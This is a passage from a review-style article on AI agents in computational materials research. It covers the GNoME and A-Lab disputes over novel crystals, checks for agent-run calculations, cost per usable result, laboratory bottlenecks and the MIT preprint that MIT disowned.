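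Each of these conditions was run only once. The evidence that notes prevent known mistakes is fairly good even so, because Huang can trace the mistakes one by one. In the third iron run, for example, the agent's searches missed a note about a required setting, and the agent ran into the error the note described. The steady rise in accuracy over three runs is much weaker evidence and could easily be a coincidence.

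### The disputes over GNoME and A-Lab

Two announcements in late 2023 raised the same problems on a far larger scale. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023) presented GNoME, the database that DREAMS-OER later searched. The Google DeepMind team reported 2.2 million new crystal structures that were stable compared with those in the Materials Project. About 381,000 of them remained stable when compared with one another. These compounds lie on the convex hull, meaning that no mixture of other compounds in the comparison has the same overall composition and a lower energy.

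Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They traced all ten entries they picked at random from the stable set to known structure types. About 11% of the entries contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium. Many others assigned very similar metals to separate positions in the crystal, although in a real sample the metals would almost certainly share those positions at random.

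This disorder is a weakness of the calculations behind most such databases. They compare energies at absolute zero, where an ordered arrangement often wins. At higher temperatures, randomness itself lowers the free energy, which decides what forms. If two elements share a position equally, the gain for each shared position is

k T ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvin. At 1,000 °C this is 0.076 electronvolts. If half of the atoms are on shared positions, the gain is 0.038 electronvolts per atom, which is more than enough to reverse many of the small energy differences that databases rely on.

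Google DeepMind replied in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* (2024) that it stood by all its claims, that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that putting different elements into known structures was intentional. The critics considered the underlying method sound. Critics later called for the paper's retraction because many of the crystals were duplicates, according to *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (*Chemical & Engineering News*, December 2025). A late-2026 review, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, describes GNoME only as having enlarged the set of predicted crystals. Its predictions seem best used as a list of candidates for further checks.

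The other dispute was about A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixes and heats powders and identifies the products from the way they scatter X-rays. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They judged that about two-thirds were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, which the software had mistaken for the predicted ordered ones.

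In January 2026, the A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) published *Author Correction*, explaining that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They re-examined the data by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive, and they removed one further compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The new analysis went through post-publication peer review. The team has given up the claim that most people had found exciting, but it still counts partly disordered versions of a compound as successes, which its critics would not.

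The laboratory has also changed its procedure so that its newer software sends ambiguous X-ray results to a human expert, according to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026). *Dara* (2025) describes a program of this type, which tries every plausible combination of compounds and, where several fit, presents them for an expert to choose between.

### Thirty-four predictions in a furnace

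Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tested predictions of this kind by trying to make 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. Eight compounds formed in the predicted structure or another ordered one. A later, more thorough literature search showed that three of the eight were already known.

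Simple filters would have avoided most of the wasted effort. Eleven of the 34 targets passed three tests: a published model gave them a low probability of disorder, the OQMD database placed them below the hull, and a machine-learned potential predicted that at least one of their low-energy structures would hold together when its atoms vibrate. All eight successes were among these eleven. The team chose the filters after seeing the results, so they will probably work less well on the next batch, but they need no new DFT calculations, and an agent or a script could easily apply them.

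Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. An agent that consulted only one database would have had no reason to doubt these entries.

### A checking procedure

These cases suggest several checks for any campaign run by an agent. The first is a known-answer test, in which the agent repeats a result that someone has already calculated with the same method. MatClaw's bulk calculation was a good test because it compared the agent's result with the published value for the same potential, not with an experimental value that the potential doesn't reproduce. It helps to withhold the answer until the agent has finished. The iron agent judged its settings partly by how close their results came to the published value, and so chose a wrong one. Matching one known answer isn't enough, because errors can cancel, as they did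 in the platinum study.

Next, the agent should save evidence of convergence with the result, covering the length of the simulation and the size of the model as well as numerical settings such as the k-point mesh. If a property depends on a rare event, the agent should also count how often the event happened. For example, a force field for switching needs training data with many crossings. Counting the crossings in MatClaw's first attempt would have shown there were none, and the attempt could have been stopped before training began.

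The easiest check is often whether a result is physically plausible. A conductivity of zero in magnetic iron, or order that increases with temperature, is a reason to stop. Some of GNoME's formulas also fail this check. Cheetham and Seshadri cite one with thirty fluorine atoms for two metal atoms, far more than the metals could bind.

Provenance means being able to trace a number back to the runs, settings and notes that produced it. QMatSuite's records let the reviewing session find the data behind the bad recommendation. The six copied values show that the software also needs to act when a reviewer rejects a setting. It should attach a warning to every result that used the setting, and refuse to reuse the setting until someone gives a reason.

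A second method is a useful check only if its errors can differ from those of the first. Szymanski and colleagues had cross-checked A-Lab's targets against data from Google DeepMind, but both sources relied on calculations of ordered crystals at absolute zero, so neither could reveal disorder. A model trained on which real crystals are disordered is a better check on DFT than another DFT database. The same reasoning applies to X-ray data. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new compound should also try to explain the pattern with known compounds, and accept that explanation if it fits equally well.

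Finally, an expert should review a random sample of the results. If a fraction p of a large collection is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains no faulty result is

(1 − p)^n

An expert needs to check 59 results to have a 95% chance of catching at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of them, and 299 if the fault affects 1%. These numbers are nearly the same for ten thousand materials as for a million. A small sample can also reveal a widespread pattern. Cheetham and Seshadri traced all ten of the entries they sampled to known structures, which was enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the same was true of at least 74% of the database.

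The expert should also examine every material at the top of the ranking. Screening selects extreme values, and a faulty calculation can produce values more extreme than those of any real material. The top ten results of a large screening may therefore contain far more errors than ten chosen at random.

### Judgement that can become a rule

Zhang and Yakobson blame MatClaw's failures on a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers pick up from experience and seldom write down. Much of it turns out to be easy to write down once somebody has seen the mistake:

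| What an experienced researcher would notice | A rule that software could apply |
|---|---|
| One picosecond is too short for copper atoms to switch | Extend the simulation until it contains a set number of crossings |
| Order should not increase with temperature | Extend any run where it does, by more than the error bars allow |
| Iron should not lose its magnetism partway through a calculation | Compare the magnetisation before and after each step |
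| Two similar metals probably share a position | Calculate the probability of disorder before recommending the compound |
| The compound may already be known | Search for the same structure with similar elements swapped |

The last rule already works quite well. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (2025) describes software that took seconds to search a database of known structures and find close matches for all 43 of A-Lab's reported crystals, including its partial successes. Two of the crystals had the same composition as an existing entry. But a search like this depends on the database being complete and correctly labelled. One of the Florida team's targets, a compound of yttrium, tin and copper, was in a standard database of known crystals, but the Materials Project still listed it as theoretical.

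Whoever writes a rule also has to state what it is for. A minimum of 20 picoseconds suits this ferroelectric but could be far too short for a battery material in which ions rarely move. Counting crossings is better because it applies to any material, as long as a researcher first identifies the event that matters.

This approach has not worked for some other decisions, such as judging which approximation is valid. MatClaw's single layer was a proper model for the researchers' question but a poor one for predicting the behaviour of a bulk crystal, and the output files contain nothing that distinguishes these two uses. A researcher can list known failures, such as PBE's errors for strongly correlated insulators, but an approximation may fail for a new class of material in a way that isn't on the list.

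What counts as a new material is partly a matter of convention. Leeman and colleagues note that chemists from different fields might disagree about whether doped silicon is a different material from pure silicon, and they ask anyone who claims a new material to explain how it differs from known ones. Di Gianluca and colleagues did so with a strict standard, under which only three of their compounds were completely new. Software can apply such a standard consistently, but people have to agree on it first, and the A-Lab team and its critics had not.

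Researchers also have to judge what is worth looking for. Leslie Schoop, one of A-Lab's critics, told 404 Media that scientists know the properties of only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 inorganic crystals already on record, and that predicting those properties might be more useful than adding millions of compounds. A team that wants to map what can exist might reasonably disagree. Checking the calculations can't settle this, because the choice depends on what the team wants the results for.

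### Will better models close the gap?

There is a good case that agents will close much of this gap. In tests by Zhang and Yakobson, Google's small Gemini models, without access to documentation, improved from 76% to 90% on questions about a standard materials library between February and December 2025. Their agent needed only one paper to learn how experts select training data, and one sentence to start checking convergence. The model that wrote QMatSuite's bad recommendation also recognised it as bad when Huang asked for a review. These agents seem to have had most of the necessary ability but failed to use it at the right moment, and training can fix that sort of weakness. Both studies also used models from early 2026 or before, which are no longer the best available.

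Huang argues that agents would still need a system of notes and reviews even if models improved. A research programme lasts for months but an agent's session lasts only hours, so even a brilliant agent loses what it learned unless something preserves it. That is a fair point about memory, but the six agents that copied a value that had a warning attached made a reasoning mistake, which a better model might well avoid.

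A stronger reply is that some information isn't available to any model. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI can't succeed without chemical insight, because data on materials are too scarce and making materials is too complicated. A model can't learn from failed attempts that laboratories leave unpublished, however well it reads. Measurements have limits too. Iron and cobalt scatter X-rays almost identically, so in two of the Florida team's alloys, the signal that would show whether the iron and cobalt atoms are ordered is at most 0.04% as strong as the main signal. More reasoning about the same X-ray pattern won't show whether they are. A better agent could recognise this and ask for a different experiment, which would be progress, but somebody would still have to do it.

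Researchers could test current models' simulation practice directly by giving them MatClaw's original instructions, without the paper or the extra demands, and running each task twenty or thirty times. They could then count how often an agent simulates long enough to see the copper atoms cross, and how often it checks convergence before reporting a Curie temperature. The first failed attempt took only 44 minutes, so dozens of repeats would be practical. If nearly all the runs succeeded, a scientist could safely stop writing those particular demands into the instructions.

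## What a usable result costs, and where the bottleneck moves

The time a scientist spends checking an agent's work is part of what each result costs, and it can easily be the largest part. Ntampaka et al. (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, advise laboratories to consider whether an AI tool gives a good return on investment, not only whether it speeds up a task. They warn that current models may waste more time than they save. For a set of calculations, the figure to compare is

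cost per usable result = (computing + model use + human checking) / share of results that hold up

All three costs are averages per run. A result holds up if it passes the checks that its purpose requires.

### Why tokens and runs mislead

Suppose that each run requires $2 of computing and one minute of a scientist's time, at $60 an hour. Agent A adds $0.15 in model costs per run, and 60% of its results are usable. Agent B adds $0.65, and 90% are usable. These success rates are invented, but the model costs are close to those of the two systems in the El Agente Potente comparison.

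A: (2.00 + 0.15 + 1.00) / 0.6 = 5.25 dollars

B: (2.00 + 0.65 + 1.00) / 0.9 = 4.06 dollars

Agent A looks four times cheaper if only tokens count, but each of its usable results costs 29% more.

Counting only runs is just as misleading, because runs use different amounts of computing. The language models in SimulCost, for example, had only ten trials per task, but their successful searches used more computing than a plain scan.

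The share of results that hold up can also change after publication. A-Lab first reported 41 compounds, but its corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36. Total spending was unchanged, so the cost per compound rose by about 14%. Some critics concluded that none of the compounds was new, and if they are right, a cost per new compound can't be calculated.

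One of the lowest published prices comes from the Toyota Research Institute, which used machine learning to screen ternary oxides, crystals made of oxygen and two other elements. According to Dairaghi, the electricity cost 2.50 dollars per compound identified. That figure excludes the cost of the computers, and "identified" means only that the software predicted the compound. The team chose six of the predicted compounds to make and reported one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen.

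Dividing 2.50 dollars by one in six gives 15 dollars per new crystal, which is far too low because it leaves out labor. *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide* (Montoya, Grimley and colleagues) was the work of twelve people, and an hour of one person's time would cost more than 15 dollars. Screening was also cheap before language models were used for it. In *Autonomous intelligent agents for accelerated materials discovery*, Montoya, Winther and colleagues (2020) ran 16 search campaigns with DFT in the cloud, using "agents" that relied on statistical models and simple rules.

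### An illustrative break-even

Preparation adds to the cost, and how much it matters depends on the number of runs. The hours and prices in this example are illustrative round numbers.

A scientist needs one property for a list of materials. Writing and testing a script takes 40 hours at 60 dollars, or 2,400 dollars. Instructing an agent takes 2 hours, or 120 dollars, but the agent then handles every material itself. This adds 1.50 dollars per run, made up of 50 cents for model use and a dollar for one extra minute of checking. The computing is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. The two methods cost the same after n runs, where

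2,400 = 120 + 1.50 n

n = 2,280 / 1.50 = 1,520

The agent is cheaper below 1,520 runs and the script is cheaper above.

A third option is for the agent to write the script. Suppose this costs 500 dollars, mostly for a scientist to review the code and test it on a few dozen materials. After that, the language model reads only the failed runs, which costs 5 cents per run when averaged over the whole set.

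| Runs | Handwritten script | Agent handles every run | Agent writes the script once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,400 | $135 | $501 |
| 100 | $2,400 | $270 | $505 |
| 1,000 | $2,400 | $1,620 | $550 |
| 10,000 | $2,400 | $15,120 | $1,000 |
| 100,000 | $2,400 | $150,120 | $5,500 |

With these numbers, having the agent write a script is cheapest from about 260 runs. At 38,000 runs, the handwritten script becomes cheapest again, but only because the example leaves out the cost of dealing with that script's failures, which someone would have to do in practice.

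Reuse also favours a script. If a group runs the same screen four times, it writes the script once but instructs the agent four times, and the break-even point between the first two methods falls to 320 runs per screen.

### How far the answer depends on checking

The dollar for checking is the least certain number in the example. It covers only the checking an agent needs beyond what a script needs. A script makes the same choices for every material, so a mistake in it often shows up in a small sample. An agent that decides case by case can make a mistake on one material and not the next, so a scientist may want to look at more of its results.

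| Extra checking per run | Agent cheaper than handwritten script below | The same, if model use were free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,560 runs | Always |
| 15 seconds | 3,040 runs | 9,120 runs |
| 1 minute | 1,520 runs | 2,280 runs |
| 5 minutes | 414 runs | 456 runs |
| 15 minutes | 147 runs | 152 runs |

Once checking takes a few minutes per run, the price of the language model hardly matters. A group that wants to use agents on larger sets would do better to automate the checks than to look for a cheaper model.

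*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) is an OpenAI study of more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. They did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The logs don't record how long they spent checking results on their own.

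The example also assumes that the script and the agent produce the same share of usable results. Suppose instead that 95% of the script's results and 85% of the agent's are usable, and that someone catches and replaces the faulty ones. Computing costs then no longer cancel out of the comparison, because each faulty result wastes a run. At 5 dollars of computing per run, the agent is cheaper up to about 960 usable results. At 50 dollars per run, which is more realistic for a long DFT calculation, that limit falls to about 290.

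A faulty result that nobody catches costs more still, because a laboratory may spend weeks trying to make the material.

### When the laboratory sets the pace

Speeding up one stage of a project helps only as much as that stage's share of the total time allows. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a stage takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

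A hypothetical project takes 100 working days, with 20 for calculations, 60 for making and testing samples, and 20 for analysis, writing and review.

| Change | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations ten times faster | 82 days | 1.22 |
| Calculations take no time at all | 80 days | 1.25 |
| Making and testing twice as fast | 70 days | 1.43 |
| Calculations ten times faster, making and testing twice as fast | 52 days | 1.92 |

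Doubling the speed of the laboratory saves more time than eliminating the calculations, which is a reason to spend money on furnaces and robots as well as on agents. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of facilities for automated experiments, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026).

A purely computational study gains much more. If calculations take 70 of the 100 days, making them ten times faster cuts the project to 37 days, a speed-up of 2.7. Analysis, writing and review then take 30 of those 37 days.

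Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios for how AI could affect different fields. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), in the economic model behind them, AI's present abilities roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI took over every step that isn't physical, output would rise by a factor of up to 15 or 16. Anthropic's economists say these results follow from assumptions and are not forecasts.

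By Amdahl's law, a factor of 16 requires that no more than about 6% of the work stay at its old speed. The imaginary project above spends 60% of its time making and testing samples, so automating everything else could make it at most 1.7 times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) likewise reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

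### What scientists report

Many scientists say that their bottleneck has already moved. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

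About 44% of respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of all respondents named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, as did closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

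People who save time with AI spend part of it checking the output. Codreanu told the journalist Peter Hall that 89% of them spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

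These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and they cover many sciences, not just materials research. People are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. The survey also can't show that AI caused the backlogs, which would grow in any laboratory that lost staff or equipment time. It didn't measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, so it can't confirm Codreanu's suspicion that many are worth considering.

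### Measured effects and the paper that MIT disowned

Measuring output directly is better than asking people, but the existing measurements are also flawed. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) discusses an analysis of 2.1 million preprints, in which authors whose papers' wording suggested they had adopted language models went on to post 36 to 60% more papers, depending on the preprint server. In later simulations where language models had no effect, the same method still produced similar increases, so it can't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

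*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) also uses publication records. It links AI to greater impact for individual scientists but a narrower range of topics across science. Neither study counts usable results, and a paper can report many calculations that don't hold up.

In November 2024, an MIT economics doctoral student posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which seemed to provide the missing measurement for materials research. It described a randomised trial among more than 1,000 researchers at an American company. Those with an AI tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, as The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* recounts. The paper drew wide press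 coverage before any journal had published it.

MIT disowned the preprint on 16 May 2025, after a confidential review prompted by allegations about the work. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT says it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. The university asked for the preprint to be withdrawn and said that the student had left. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the preprint, said that they had raised concerns and that nobody should rely on its results. MIT has not published the review's findings, citing student privacy law.

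*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer trained in materials science, lists warning signs that were visible from the start. Very few companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and even fewer spread them fairly evenly across fields as different as biomaterials and metal alloys. Nearly every analysis gave a clean, significant result, which is rare in a trial of this kind.

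The paper's measures were also doubtful, so the figure of 44% more materials would have been hard to interpret even with sound data. The paper scored a new material's quality by how close properties such as the band gap came to a target, although a company may care more about durability, price or ease of manufacture. It also put the novelty of all materials on a single scale, although how closely new materials resemble older ones differs greatly between classes such as alloys and polymers.

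No comparable trial seems to have replaced it. The available figures for materials laboratories mostly measure speed. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A count of experiments per day leaves out the work people still have to do. They interpret the results, and when a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and may try to fix it from bed.

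A computational group could run a small trial by randomly assigning routine studies to an agent or to the group's usual scripts and logging every hour of preparation and checking. Someone who doesn't know which method produced each result would decide whether it holds up. Forty or fifty studies might be enough to detect a large difference in the hours needed per usable result.

### New kinds of study or a longer queue

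Cheaper calculations can justify studies that nobody would have paid for before. In the break-even example, a study of 100 materials costs 2,400 dollars with a handwritten script and 270 dollars with an agent. A group that values the answer at 500 dollars would therefore do the study only with the agent. Matej Balog, a scientist at Google DeepMind, says agents in general let researchers do work that was previously beyond them. The company also expects laboratories to spend more on agents, even as each unit of AI capability gets cheaper, because agents will take on longer tasks.

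Researchers had mostly studied metal phosphosulfides, compounds of a metal with phosphorus and sulphur, one at a time because they are hard to make. *Machine-Learning-Assisted Discovery and Accelerated Synthesis of Metal Phosphosulfides* (Sanz Rodrigo, Kryger-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluated 909 hypothetical ones with DFT and found 19 previously unknown compounds that should be stable, including the first based on silicon and germanium. The gain came from applying cheap computing to a whole family of compounds, and a workflow manager could run a survey like this without an agent.

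Researchers can also use the savings to get better evidence instead of more candidates. They could repeat a simulation that barely passed its threshold, such as MatClaw's, or recalculate the top-ranked candidates with a second method. This raises the share of results that hold up without adding candidates to anyone's queue.

On the opposite view, most of the new calculations will produce candidates that nobody has time to make. GNoME already offers about 381,000 supposedly stable crystals. One laboratory working continuously at the pace of A-Lab's first run, which attempted 57 targets in 17 days, would need 311 years to try them all once. AI may also steer researchers towards less interesting candidates. About half of the scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

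The queue is a serious problem for studies that aim to propose new materials. It matters much less when the calculation itself answers the question, as in mapping where a material's behaviour changes or explaining an existing measurement. Those studies are limited only by computing time and readers' attention.

Even for new materials, calculations can make laboratory testing more productive if researchers use them to rule out candidates. Suppose a laboratory can test two candidates a month and one in ten works. It finds a good material every five months on average, however many candidates are waiting. If better screening raises the success rate to three in ten, it finds one about every seven weeks with the same equipment. Such a gain may be possible. The filters that Di Gianluca and colleagues applied to their furnace experiments would have tripled the success rate, but the team chose those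 filters when it already had the results.
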